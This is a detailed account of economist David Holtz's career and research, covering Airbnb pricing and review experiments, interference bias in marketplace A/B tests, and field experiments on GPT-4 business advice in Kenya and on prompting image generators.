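# David Holtz: career and research, from Airbnb and MIT Sloan to Berkeley Haas and Columbia

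## From physics to data science at Airbnb, 2010–2015

David Holtz is an assistant professor at Columbia Business School. He studies online marketplaces, how to run experiments on them, and the effects of generative AI. He earned a physics degree at Princeton in 2010 and then worked for technology companies in California. The last was the home-rental site Airbnb, which he left in 2015 for a doctorate at the MIT Sloan School of Management. He finished the doctorate in 2021, taught at the Haas School of Business at the University of California, Berkeley, from July 2021 to June 2025, and moved to Columbia in July 2025. He has also been a paid part-time visiting researcher at OpenAI since 2025. These dates come from his curriculum vitae (Holtz, 2026). He is not David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney.

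His Princeton thesis was about galaxy clusters in data from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope in Chile, and he co-authored two of the project's papers, one of them with more than a hundred other people. He received a master's degree in physics and astronomy from Johns Hopkins University in 2013, but had already joined TrialPay, a payments company in Palo Alto that Visa later bought, as a product manager in 2012. In 2013 he became a data scientist there, then worked as a data science engineer at another start-up, Yub. In 2014 he developed and taught "Intro to Data Science" for Udacity, which sells online courses. More than 40,000 people have enrolled in the course.

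He also joined Airbnb as a data scientist in 2014. He was a founding member of its algorithmic pricing team, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *David Holtz*, a biography from his Berkeley years.

### Pricing a night that expires

Airbnb is a two-sided marketplace, a platform that matches hosts who have rooms with guests who want them. Hosts set their own prices, which is hard because they can't sell a night once it has passed, whereas a shop can sell an unsold lamp the next day. A host needs a price low enough to fill the room but not so low that it earns less than a guest would have paid.

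Ifrach, Holtz and colleagues (2020), in *Demand prediction for time-expiring inventory*, a patent that Airbnb applied for in 2015, set out a way to help. The method treats every night of every listing as a separate item for sale. For each one, the software gathers a list of features: the price, the number of days left before the night in question, the location, the number of beds, the average rating, how many people have viewed the listing, how many are searching in the neighborhood, whether an event such as the Super Bowl is on nearby. It then adds up a score,

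D(f) = w₁(f₁) + w₂(f₂) + … + wₘ(fₘ),

where each f is the value of one feature and each w is a curve, learned from past data, that gives that feature's contribution to demand.

The past data consist of nights that have already passed. A night counts as a positive example if a guest requested it before it expired, and as a negative example otherwise. The same night can supply several examples, taken at different times before the date. If a guest requested the room and then cancelled, examples from before the request stay positive, but those from after the cancellation are negative unless another guest requested it.

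The score, 0.735 in the patent's example, has no unit and is not a probability. A second model uses how often past nights with a given score drew a request to convert the score into the likelihood of one. The software then replaces the current price with a series of higher and lower ones, keeping every other feature the same, computes the likelihood at each price, and fits a curve through the results. In the simplest version, the suggested price is the one at which price times likelihood is greatest.

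In a made-up example, a room priced at $100 has a 60% chance of a request, so the host can expect $60. If the chance is 45% at $120, the host can expect $54, and if it is 70% at $90, the host can expect $63. The tip would be to lower the price to $90.

Adding up separate curves is a fairly simple kind of machine learning, so a developer can see what each feature contributed. Airbnb wrote on its engineering blog that it had built software for models people could interpret, partly so it could give hosts reasons along with the price tips. Hosts saw a color, green for a good chance of a booking and red for a poor one, and could change the price with a click.

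However, hosts charge more for nights they expect to sell, so high prices and full rooms often go together in the records. Unless the features capture everything that makes a night popular, the model will underestimate how many guests a higher price drives away. Any model that learns from prices people chose for themselves has this problem.

The standard way around this is a field experiment, which randomly assigns real people or firms to different conditions in their ordinary setting. Technology firms call the online kind an A/B test. The treatment group gets the change, and the control group does not. Because assignment is random, the change very probably caused any difference in results between large groups. The average treatment effect is the mean difference the change causes across everyone in the study. Holtz would later analyze an experiment on Airbnb's prices for his doctorate, but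 he first worked on experiments about reviews.

### Hiding each review until both are in

Airbnb guests sleep in strangers' homes, and both sides agree to this largely because of the site's reputation system, in which guests and hosts rate and review each other. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020), a short article for managers, explains that people behave better when a bad review would hurt them, and that reviews help the platform find and remove those who don't. It also describes how these systems go wrong. People who fear a bad review in return stay quiet or flatter, many people never write reviews, and those who do may not be typical. Ratings also creep upward. On the freelancing site Upwork, about 81% of ratings were between 4.75 and 5 stars by 2014.

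Co-author Andrey Fradkin, an economist at Boston University who also worked at Airbnb, is Holtz's main collaborator on this subject. Their two experiments deal with the first two of these faults.

Under Airbnb's old rules, guests and hosts had 30 days after checkout to review each other, and each review appeared as soon as it was submitted. A guest with a complaint had good reason to hold back, because the host could read it and write a negative review in return. A host could also post a warm review early in the hope of getting one back. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2018), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, studied a change meant to stop both behaviors. Elena Grewal, then at Airbnb, was the main designer of the experiment, which began on May 8, 2014. For a third of hosts, the treatment group, the site hid each review until both sides had written one or 14 days had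 passed. For another third, the control group, reviews still appeared immediately but also had to be written within 14 days, so the groups differed only in when reviews became visible.

*Bias and Reciprocity in Online Reviews* (Fradkin, Grewal and colleagues, 2015), an early draft of the research, compared 60,743 trips in the control group with 61,018 in the treatment group. It used only the first trip for each host, because a change in reviews might affect who books next.

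Hiding reviews got more people to write them. In the draft, the share of guests who left a review rose from 67% to 69%, and the share of hosts from 72% to 79%. Curiosity probably explains much of this, because users who wanted to read the other side's review right away now had to write their own first. In the published version, Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) found that hiding reviews made guests 39% more likely to review within a day of the host's review, and hosts 74% more likely to review within a day of the guest's.

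The reviews also became slightly less positive. Five-star ratings fell from 74% to 73% of guests' ratings. Holtz and Fradkin reported that the average rating fell by 0.25%, and that reviews with negative text became 12% more common from guests and 17% more common from hosts. Yet one-star ratings from guests fell by 31%, since some of them had been retaliatory.

Airbnb privately asked hosts and guests whether they would recommend each other, and never displayed the answers. These answers let the researchers separate retaliation from trips that had gone badly for both sides. Holding the host's private answer constant, Fradkin and colleagues found in the draft that a negative review from a host strongly predicted a negative one from the guest when the guest could read the host's review, but that the link almost vanished when the guest could not.

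The new policy made reviews a little more honest but did not measurably improve how the market worked. The worry in a market like this is adverse selection, in which buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad, so the bad ones go on selling. Fradkin and colleagues found that the policy did not reduce it. Guests in the treatment group also did not use Airbnb more afterward. The estimated effects on their later trips and nights were all slightly negative, by 1% or less, and hard to distinguish from zero. This is perhaps to be expected, because the policy moved the five-star share by only about a percentage point and the site rounded average ratings to the nearest half star, so a guest choosing between two apartments would rarely have seen a difference.

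Airbnb nevertheless gave everyone the new system in July 2014. Review rates in the control group quickly rose to the treatment group's level, which suggests that users had not needed time to learn the rule.

### Paying for the missing reviews

In the second experiment, Airbnb offered money to guests who had not written a review. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) analyzes the program, which ran from April 2014 to May 2016 on listings that had been booked but had no reviews yet. If a guest had not written a review about eight or nine days after checkout, Airbnb sent an email. Guests of the 326,602 control listings got the usual reminder, while guests of the 328,266 treatment listings got a reminder that offered $25 off a future Airbnb stay in return for a review. The program probably cost around $250,000, by the researchers' estimate.

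The coupon raised the share of these guests who wrote a review from 24.19% to 37.05%, an increase of 53%. (The 70% in the 2020 article matches the figure in the 2015 draft, which covered only the first few months.) The average rating fell from 4.48 stars to 4.41, so the coupon brought in some of the less enthusiastic opinions that the site had been missing, but not all of them. Even in the treatment group, trips that led to a complaint to Airbnb were less likely than others to get a review.

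It failed to help hosts sell more nights. Over the next 120 days, control listings sold an average of 15.04 nights, and treatment listings sold 0.02 more. Booking value rose by about $4 on a base of $1,639, well within the margin of error. Treatment listings got about 1% more bookings, but the stays were about 1% shorter.

The coupon raised the review rate by only 12.86 percentage points, so even a large effect of reviews would look small when averaged over all the listings. Fradkin and Holtz therefore divided each effect by that increase to estimate the effect on a listing that got a review because of the coupon. Such a review added about a third of a booking, or 9%, over the 120 days. The estimate for nights sold was still close to zero, and they could rule out a gain of more than 8%.

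They gave three reasons. First, most of these listings would soon have gotten a review anyway. All of them had already attracted at least one guest without having any reviews, and other guests followed; the median treatment listing got its first review only six days before the median control listing. Second, Airbnb showed a listing's star rating only after it had three ratings, and then as a rounded average, so a single paid rating was never visible by itself. Third, a host can sell each night only once, so more interest in a night that would have sold anyway earns the host nothing extra.

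The first of these also limits how far the result generalizes. The program never reached listings that could not attract a first guest, so the result provides little evidence about the sellers for whom a review might matter most.

Matches between guests and hosts also got slightly worse, which was less expected. Over the following 360 days, guests who had stayed at treatment listings booked about 0.08 fewer Airbnb nights than the 5.59 booked by guests of control listings. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the researchers adjusted for the kinds of guests and trips involved. They explain the gap by saying that a paid five-star review was a weaker sign of quality than an unpaid one. Listings that received five stars in the treatment group went on to earn slightly lower ratings than those that received five stars in the control group, possibly because some guests who took the coupon gave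 the top score out of politeness. So although the average rating fell, the same rating indicated a slightly worse listing in the treatment group. Fradkin and Holtz advise caution about the comparison of five-star listings, since it includes only listings that got a review, and the coupon affected which ones did.

Both studies began inside Airbnb and took years to publish. Holtz signed the 2015 draft with a company email address, alongside Fradkin, Grewal and another colleague, Matthew Pearson. That draft covered both experiments, as did a later version, *The determinants of online review informativeness* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2017). The team then split the work in two, and *Marketing Science* published the paper on hidden reviews in October 2021 and the one on paid reviews in April 2023. Everyone who wrote the second paper had worked for Airbnb and had held stock in it, which they disclosed,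 though an interested party would be unlikely to hope for a finding that the company's own program was not worthwhile. The finding also differed somewhat from what the researchers had expected. In 2015, with a few months of data and no results yet on later bookings, Fradkin and colleagues had suggested that getting more guests to write reviews could make the market more efficient.

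## Doctoral research at MIT Sloan, 2015–2021

Holtz did his doctorate in MIT Sloan's Information Technology group. His adviser, Sinan Aral, studies how behavior spreads through social networks and was his most frequent co-author in these years. The other two members of his dissertation committee were Dean Eckles, who works on experiments in social networks, and John Horton, an economist who studies online labor markets.

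According to his CV, Holtz was a research intern at Facebook in 2016 and 2017, at Spotify in 2019 and at Microsoft Research in 2020. He wrote papers with employees of all three. His dissertation, *Essays on the Design of Online Marketplaces and Platforms* (Holtz, 2021), has one chapter on podcast recommendations at Spotify and two on a problem that distorts experiments in marketplaces. It won the 2021 Nunamaker-Chen Dissertation Award from the Information Systems Society of INFORMS, a professional association for operations research and analytics.

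### Why a marketplace test can mislead

An A/B test works only if the control group shows what would have happened without the change. In a marketplace it often doesn't, because sellers compete for the same buyers, so a change that drives buyers away from one seller sends some of them to another. This effect of one participant's treatment on another's outcome is called interference.

Suppose two similar apartments on the same street each sell 10 nights a month. The platform raises its fee on the first one only. The first apartment then sells 7 nights and the second sells 12, so the fee seems to reduce sales by 5 nights. But if the platform raises the fee on both, guests gain nothing by switching, and each apartment sells 9 nights, a true loss of 1. The test exaggerated the loss because two of the three nights the first apartment lost went to the second, which was the basis for comparison.

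A company usually cares about the true loss, since it will eventually apply the fee to everyone or to no one. Researchers call this the total average treatment effect, which is the average outcome if everyone gets the change minus the average outcome if nobody does. They cannot observe both situations at once.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, the main paper to come out of this research, describe the problem with a simple model:

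Y = α + βZ + γρ + ε

Y is the number of bookings a listing gets, and α is the number it would get if no listing had the higher fee. Z is 1 if the listing has the higher fee and 0 otherwise. ρ is the share of its competitors that have the higher fee, and ε is random variation. In the invented example, α is 10, β is −3 and γ is +2, so the total effect is β + γ, or −1.

In a large market where a coin toss sets each listing's fee, about half of every listing's competitors have the higher fee, regardless of the listing's own fee. The γ terms therefore cancel and the comparison gives β, or −3, which is closer than −5 but still three times the true loss.

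Cluster randomization assigns all the listings in a group of competitors to the same condition. If a share s of each listing's competitors are in its cluster, the comparison gives β + γs. The estimate is −2 when half of the competitors are in the cluster and −1, the correct value, when all of them are.

Researchers had already used this method in social networks, where the effect on neighbors usually has the same sign as the effect on the person treated. For example, a campaign that persuades people to get vaccinated will probably persuade some of their friends too. In a marketplace the signs are usually opposite, so it was not obvious that clustering would still help. Holtz and colleagues proved that in a linear model like this one, clustering never increases the bias, however badly the researchers draw the clusters. The proof assumes that the change affects demand for all treated listings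 in the same direction, and that its effects on competitors also share a single direction. So it does not cover price suggestions like those Holtz had worked on at Airbnb, which raise demand for some rooms and lower it for others.

### A simulated Miami

Blake and Coey had already found in 2014 that ignoring interference made an eBay email campaign look about twice as effective as it was. Holtz presented the first version of *Limiting Bias From Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* at a workshop in Dublin in 2016. It became his master's thesis, Holtz (2018), and then a paper by Holtz and Aral (2020). By his later account, the thesis was the first work to propose cluster randomization for online marketplaces.

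The research used public data on 8,855 Airbnb listings in and around Miami. Holtz and Aral counted two listings as substitutes if they were within a mile of each other, offered the same type of room, and took about the same number of guests. The average listing had about 174 substitutes. A standard algorithm then sorted the listings into 169 clusters, with many pairs of substitutes within clusters and few between them.

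The next step was to simulate one night's bookings. A thousand guests arrived one at a time, each with preferences about location, room type, price and quality. Each guest saw up to ten available listings and booked the best one if it was good enough, making it unavailable to later guests. Any interference between listings came from guests choosing among them, because the program included no direct effect of one listing on another.

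Because this was a simulation, Holtz and Aral could compare a world in which every host cut prices with one in which none did, which no company can do. Cutting all prices by 20% hardly changed the share of listings that guests booked, and it cost the average listing $1.33 in revenue. But when prices fell for only a random half of the listings, those listings took bookings from the other half. The usual comparison between the two groups therefore suggested that lower prices increased bookings, and it understated the lost revenue.

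Cluster randomization reduced this bias by as much as 62%, but it also made the results much noisier. With 169 clusters to assign instead of 8,855 listings, a few unusual neighborhoods in the same group could swing the result. The root-mean-square error, which measures how far a typical estimate falls from the truth and counts both bias and noise, rose by as much as 75%. A company running one clustered experiment could therefore expect a less accurate estimate than it would get by randomizing individual listings. Holtz and Aral concluded that clustering might make sense only where a company expects the bias to be large, or large enough to make a harmful change look helpful.

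The simulation probably overstated somewhat how well the clusters worked, since location, room type and capacity both defined the substitutes and limited what each guest saw. A real company does not know exactly how its customers choose. The researchers needed a real marketplace to measure the bias in practice, and they proposed running two kinds of experiment side by side.

### Two experiments on one fee

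From March 16 to 21, 2019, Airbnb raised the fee that guests paid on some listings and lowered it on others. Holtz and colleagues used the change for a meta-experiment, an experiment that compares two ways of running an experiment. It covered 2,602,782 listings, with the higher-fee listings as the treatment group and the lower-fee listings as the control group.

The clusters were based on guests' browsing. Software Airbnb already used learned 16 numbers for each listing from the sequences of listings people viewed in a single search session, so that listings people tended to view together got similar numbers. Another algorithm began with all the listings in one cluster and kept splitting clusters in two. The researchers used the resulting clusters of up to 1,000 listings each.

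They then randomly assigned a quarter of the clusters to individual randomization and the rest to cluster randomization. In the first arm, each listing had its own 50% chance of the higher fee, so a guest comparing similar apartments would often see both fees. In the second arm, every listing in a cluster got the same fee, so a guest would more often see only one. Because the clusters were assigned to arms at random and the fees were the same in both, a difference between the two arms' estimates of the fee's effect that is too large to be luck points to interference.

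The higher fee appeared to reduce bookings per listing by 0.345 with individual randomization and by 0.277 with cluster randomization. (Airbnb had the researchers multiply all such figures by an undisclosed constant, so only their ratio has a clear meaning.) The gap of 0.068 is 19.76% of the first estimate, give or take 9.06 percentage points. About a fifth of the apparent reduction was therefore bookings shifting from listings with the higher fee to listings with the lower one.

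A fifth is a lower bound, because some guests still compared listings in different clusters. The estimate is also uncertain, with a range of roughly 11% to 29%. The share was higher, at 32.60%, in both the 2020 preprint and the dissertation. The drop may be partly because the published analysis, which *Management Science* put online in 2024, excludes newer listings, whose fees did not change.

A company that relied on the individually randomized result would overestimate how sensitive guests are to fees, and would probably charge too little. The researchers included a small economic model in which decisions based on biased estimates reduce a platform's profit.

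Holtz and colleagues also checked whether hosts caused the interference by looking at each other's listings. Only 21.3% of hosts looked at any competing listing in their own area in the month before the experiment, so competition for guests is the more likely cause.

If so, interference should be weaker where rooms are scarce, because nearly all of them get booked whatever the fee. Consistent with this, interference accounted for an estimated 12% of the measured effect in areas with many searches per available night and 29% in areas with few. The estimate was 26% in areas where guests mostly compared listings within a cluster and 15% elsewhere, which is consistent with better clusters removing more bias. Neither difference was statistically significant, even with more than two million listings.

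The clustered arm had three times as many listings as the other arm, yet its standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, was almost the same, at 0.012 against 0.013. Three times as much data would normally have reduced it to about 0.0075. A clustered experiment on Airbnb therefore needed about two and a half times as many listings as an ordinary one to be equally precise, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between areas and for each listing's past bookings.

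For smaller changes, this drawback can be prohibitive. The dissertation also reports a meta-experiment on the algorithm that suggests prices to hosts. Hosts can ignore the suggestions, which dilutes any effect, and Holtz presents the experiment as an example of how hard interference can be to detect.

Companies can also randomize buyers and sellers at the same time and apply the change only when both are in the treatment group, or switch the whole marketplace back and forth between the two conditions. But a host cannot set different prices for guests in different experimental groups, and guests on Airbnb often take days or weeks to book, so a switch on Monday might still affect bookings on Friday. Holtz and colleagues recommend randomizing by cluster for changes that a platform has to make seller by seller and whose effects linger.

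Airbnb reversed the two groups for a week in April 2019 to make up for any harm to hosts. The company could review the paper and remove confidential information. Two of the researchers worked there, and Holtz disclosed a financial interest in the company.

### Podcasts, ratings, COVID-19 and remote work

Interference was a much smaller concern in the Spotify study, because one person's listening does not use up a podcast. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz, Carterette and colleagues analyzed an experiment on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in the spring of 2019, everyone in the experiment saw a row of ten podcast suggestions near the top of the app's home screen. A neural network chose the treatment group's suggestions using each person's music history. The control group saw the most popular podcasts among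 people of their age group, gender and country. Spotify fixed both sets of suggestions before the test began, so one group's listening could not change the other group's suggestions.

Personal recommendations increased podcast streams by 28.90%, mostly by getting more people to try one. Among those who listened, the variety of each person's podcasts was 11.51% lower, as measured by Shannon entropy, which is zero when all of someone's listening falls in one category and grows as it spreads over more of them. The differences between listeners grew by 5.96%.

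Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that the figure for individual variety is less reliable than the one for streams. The recommendations changed who listened to podcasts at all, and a newcomer who tries only one will score low on variety. They therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened in either group, and again found a decline. But those people also played slightly fewer podcasts, which alone could have narrowed their range. In an experiment published in 2019, Lee and Hosanagar had found nearly the opposite pattern, with recommendations leaving individual variety the same or higher and making the overall market less diverse. Holtz's curriculum vitae still listed the Spotify paper as under revision for *Management Science* in August 2026.

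In their study of ratings, Holtz, Aral and P. Alex Dow randomized entire US states to deal with interference. Ratings affect both buyers and sellers, so giving them to half the people in a town would have changed the market for the other half. The marketplace was part of a large social network. The researchers disguised the names of both, but disclosed that Dow was a Facebook employee during part of the work and that Holtz was an intern and later a contractor there. Holtz, Diana MacLean and Aral had earlier studied Facebook groups where people buy and sell, and found more mutual interest in trading where members had denser social ties. This finding raised the question of whether such a market needs ratings.

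In *Can Social Networks Substitute for Reputation Systems?* (2026), Holtz, Dow and Aral compared 25 states that got a rating system between December 2017 and February 2018 with 24 that got it on February 22, 2018. They detected no effect on activity, prices or reports of bad behavior. The estimated change in visitors was −0.3%, and the data were consistent with anything from −1.1% to +0.5%. They suggest that profiles and mutual friends may already have provided the trust that ratings usually supply. In a separate test by the company, shoppers were more likely to message a seller when they saw social information about that person, which slightly supports this explanation.

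There are simpler explanations, though. Buyers and sellers rated each other less than 3% of the time, and ratings appeared only on a separate profile page in the mobile app, where sellers could hide them. The head start was also short, since 19 of the 25 treatment states got ratings on January 25, only four weeks before the control states. The researchers followed the market until May, but once the control states had ratings too, the comparison could only show whether a few extra weeks had mattered. So although the result is good evidence that this rating system did little at first, it only weakly supports the idea that social networks can replace ratings.

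When the pandemic came, Holtz and Aral applied the same idea to regions. They were now studying interference itself, and they could not assign policies at random or redraw the clusters. If one state closes its businesses while its neighbor stays open, people can cross the border, and they may also be influenced by friends elsewhere. *Interdependence and the Cost of Uncoordinated Responses to COVID-19*, which they wrote with Michael Zhao and thirteen others, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2020. Holtz later cited it as evidence that peers' behavior affects how much people move around. A second paper by Zhao, Holtz and Aral, published in *Science Advances* in July 2021, covered geographic and social spillovers from closures and reopenings in the United States.

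The pandemic also led Holtz to study remote work with Longqi Yang, Jaime Teevan and other co-authors. *Nature Human Behaviour* published their paper, *The Effects of Remote Work on Collaboration Among Information Workers*, in September 2021. Connections between people matter here too, because working from home is different when the rest of the team is in the office than when the whole team is at home. Comparing individual remote and office workers therefore cannot by itself show what happens when an entire company goes remote.

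## Berkeley Haas and the first experiments on generative AI, 2021–2025

At Haas, Holtz was an assistant professor in the Management of Organizations group and the Entrepreneurship and Innovation group. He taught courses on marketplace design and on generative AI for managers. He began to study generative AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023, one of his experiments gave small businesses in Kenya an AI adviser, and another had people use image generators to copy pictures.

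### A business adviser on WhatsApp

Mentors and training can help small businesses in poorer countries, but most programs cost hundreds of dollars per owner. An AI adviser would cost a few dollars. Experiments from 2023 on tasks such as writing and customer support had found that AI helped the weakest workers most, which gave some reason to hope it would help struggling businesses catch up.

Holtz tested this with four colleagues. The lead author, Nicholas Otis, was a doctoral student at Haas, and Solène Delecourt was an assistant professor in the same Management of Organizations group as Holtz. Rowan Clarke was a doctoral student at Harvard Business School, where Rembrand Koning is a professor. Koning is also a principal investigator at the HBS AI Institute, formerly the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, which helped fund the study. He and Delecourt had earlier studied when advice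 helps start-ups, and he had co-authored a trial with entrepreneurs in Togo. The names after Otis are in alphabetical order, so Holtz's position in the list doesn't show how much he contributed.

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (February 2024 draft), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 business owners through Facebook advertisements. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Their businesses included fast-food stands, poultry farms and internet cafés. Nine in ten made a monthly profit of between about $15 and $340.

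Starting in May 2023, the researchers surveyed all the owners three times, then randomly gave 322 of them access to an assistant on WhatsApp. The assistant ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, and was instructed to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with little money. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to learn more about one of them. The other 318 owners, the control group, got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, which served as a placebo because few people read such guides. Four more surveys followed over the next two months, and 97% of the owners completed all of them.

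The outcome was an index combining each owner's revenue and profit over the past week and the past month. Before the later surveys began, the researchers registered a plan to look separately at owners who had started above and below the median on this index.

On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. In the later surveys, owners with the assistant reported a mean monthly profit of 25,987 Kenyan shillings, against 25,699 in the control group. But the weaker and stronger halves seem to have fared quite differently. The final version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026), published in *Management Science* in July, found that the weaker half did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while the stronger half "may have benefited by over 15%".

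The evidence that the assistant hurt weaker businesses is fairly good, while the evidence that it helped stronger ones is only suggestive. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the assistant had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Testing several differences at once makes it more likely that one will have a low p-value by chance. The 2024 draft did not adjust for this, but Otis and colleagues did in the online appendix to the final version. The corrected p-values are 0.02 for the loss, 0.09 for the gain and 0.02 for the difference between the two halves. The estimated gain is larger than the loss, but the incomes of stronger businesses also vary more, which makes any effect on them harder to measure.

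Interference, the problem Holtz had studied at Airbnb, probably does not explain the split. The stronger owners could have taken customers from the weaker ones, but the participants were spread across a country of more than 50 million people, so few would have competed with each other.

The five researchers were less careful when they wrote for managers. Their MIT Sloan Management Review article, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, April 2026), stated without qualification that the assistant had raised revenues and profits by 15% in the stronger half. The evidence for this gain is weaker than the evidence that the assistant hurt the other half. The article also reports that 80% of the owners had never used generative AI, which contradicts the appendix, where 36% were using ChatGPT at least once a week before the experiment.

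### Harder questions or worse choices

The researchers changed their explanation for the split over time. In the February 2024 draft, they argued that weaker businesses had asked for help with harder problems. Software scored each question by how closely it resembled a description of a business in serious trouble. One question near the top of the scale came from an owner whose shop was going bankrupt because nobody was buying, a problem no adviser could have done much about. One near the bottom came from an owner with 20,000 shillings to spend on expansion. But the difference between the two halves was slight, with a p-value of 0.10 when comparing owners and 0.04 when comparing individual messages.

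In a later revision, Otis and colleagues abandoned this idea, reporting that the weaker and stronger halves of owners had asked much the same questions and received much the same advice. They sorted the questions into ten topics and found a similar mix in both halves. They also trained a model to predict which half an owner was in. It was right 49.2% of the time using the owner's questions and 48.2% using the assistant's answers, while always guessing the larger group would have been right 51.8% of the time.

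Stronger and weaker owners differed in what they did with it. The later surveys asked owners to describe recent changes to their businesses. Stronger owners with the assistant tended to describe specific changes, and some credited the AI. One had started renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another had found a way to get power during blackouts. Weaker owners with the assistant more often described advertising or cutting prices. In the final appendix, 41% of weaker owners in the control group mentioned discounts or advertising, and the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points.

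The appendix includes the full conversation of one weaker owner, a milk seller who had raised prices when a supplier did and then lost customers. The assistant's suggestions included explaining the increase, offering loyalty points and selling smaller quantities. When the seller asked for more on pricing, it suggested, among other offers, a free liter for anyone who bought ten and "buy one get one free," which a business whose costs have just risen can hardly afford. The conversation does not show whether the seller tried them. When the seller later wanted to add another product, the assistant proposed other dairy products, such as cheese and yogurt. The seller could not find a reliable supplier, customers did not like the new products, and the yogurt failed. The assistant then suggested making cheese. It never asked the seller about costs or customers, although it had been instructed to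 learn about each business first.

A stronger owner, who ran a fast-food stand beside a minibus terminal, pushed back more, pointing out that unusual dishes would raise prices for customers with little money and that passing travelers' opinions might be unreliable. The owner tried a special menu, reported fair returns, and then asked whether to change everything.

These cases fit the new explanation, but the evidence for it is still indirect. The researchers developed it after seeing the results, and they did not randomly assign owners to follow a particular kind of advice. Their planned survey questions about management, innovation and use of time had shown no consistent pattern. The appendix also shows that 55% of the stronger owners in the control group mentioned discounts or advertising, slightly more than the roughly 53% of weaker owners with the assistant who did so. Such changes therefore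 can't be bad for every business. They may have hurt businesses they did not suit, or the loss may have had another cause.

The results also depend on owners' own reports of their revenue and profit. Some may have exaggerated their success to please the researchers, which casts more doubt on the gain than on the loss. The follow-up lasted only about two months, so the losses could include spending on changes that paid off later. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the owners had only about five minutes of training. A newer model might give the milk seller better advice, or at least ask a few questions first, but it would not necessarily help an owner choose among five reasonable suggestions.

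The harm to weaker businesses raised an ethical question too. Otis and colleagues argue in the appendix that nobody knew beforehand whether the assistant would help, and that owners could stop using it at any time. They also thought testing the assistant on a few hundred businesses was better than letting millions adopt a harmful tool or denying them a useful one.

Other research does not settle how far the pattern extends. *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, also published in *Management Science*, reports a controlled experiment in which AI improved performance more for people who had started with low ability. This is the opposite of the Kenyan result, but the experiment did not test advice to businesses. Among people of equal ability, those who judged their own ability accurately gained more. The two results would be easier to reconcile if the weaker owners in Kenya misjudged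 their ability to pick out good advice, but the Kenyan surveys did not measure this.

Holtz told Columbia Business School that AI "was actually deepening inequality" between the weakest and strongest businesses in the experiment, and that people need expertise to benefit from it. He said there was some evidence that human coaches could help fill the gap. He was also optimistic, calling the experiment "just a few tweaks away" from something that would probably help the great majority of people. He may be right, but the experiment tested only one version of the assistant, and that version did not detectably help the average business.

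### Better models or better prompts

Holtz, Eaman Jahani of the University of Maryland and Siddharth Suri of Microsoft Research led the experiment with image generators to find out how much of the benefit of a better model depends on the people using it. Benjamin Manning of MIT designed much of the experiment, and four others took part.

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) analyzed 1,893 people who had tried to recreate a picture in December 2023 by typing descriptions, known as prompts, into an image generator. Each person had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. Everyone earned $4, and the best fifth got another $8. Each person used one of three OpenAI systems, without knowing which: DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting the prompts. Software measured how similar each image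 was to the target.

People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people with DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on the similarity scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To find out how much the prompts had contributed, the researchers took the prompts people had written for DALL-E 2 and ran them on DALL-E 3. They could then split the gain in two:

total gain = (old prompts on new model − old prompts on old model) + (new prompts on new model − old prompts on new model)

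The effect of the model was 0.0084, or 51% of the gain, and the effect of people changing their prompts was 0.0079, or nearly all of the rest.

This split depends on whether the calculation changes the model or the prompts first. If it had changed the prompts first, they would have accounted for only about an eighth of the gain. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 3 prompts on DALL-E 2, those prompts scored only 0.0020 higher than the old ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The longer prompts helped mainly because the new model could follow them. The figure of about half is therefore best read as the share of the gain people would lose if they got a better model but kept prompting as before. Even that is an inference, because nobody in the experiment switched models. The researchers compared people who had learned to use DALL-E 2 with others who had learned to use DALL-E 3.

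GPT-4's rewriting removed 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3, often because it added details participants hadn't asked for or slightly changed their meaning. DALL-E 3 also helped weaker participants more than stronger ones, as in most earlier experiments but unlike in Kenya. Copying a picture is a much narrower task than running a shop, and participants could see right away whether a new prompt had worked.

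*Information Systems Research* published an expanded version in April 2026 (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026). It added a second task, bringing the totals to 3,750 participants and nearly 37,000 prompts. On this creative, open-ended task, most of the improvement came from the model, and changes in prompts mattered little. Automatic prompt rewriting could help modestly if it suited the task. Holtz told Columbia Business School that forecasts tend to assume productivity will keep growing as models improve, but that people have to keep changing how they use the models to get the full benefit. The second task's results suggest that this applies to some kinds of work much more than others.

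Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, helped fund the research and employed Suri. Holtz had once been a paid intern at Microsoft and was a visiting researcher there when the team released the April 2025 draft.

### Algorithms that learn from each other

Holtz also continued to study experiments that give misleading results. With two Berkeley co-authors and six Google employees, he studied a problem that arises when a company tests one recommendation algorithm against another. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) named it symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. The Web Conference, a computer science conference, published the paper in 2025.

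In such a test, some users get recommendations from the new algorithm and the rest get them from the old one. Both algorithms often keep learning during the test from the same pool of click data. Each benefits from data the other has collected, so neither performs as it would alone. Interference on Airbnb came from listings competing for guests, but this bias can arise without competition.

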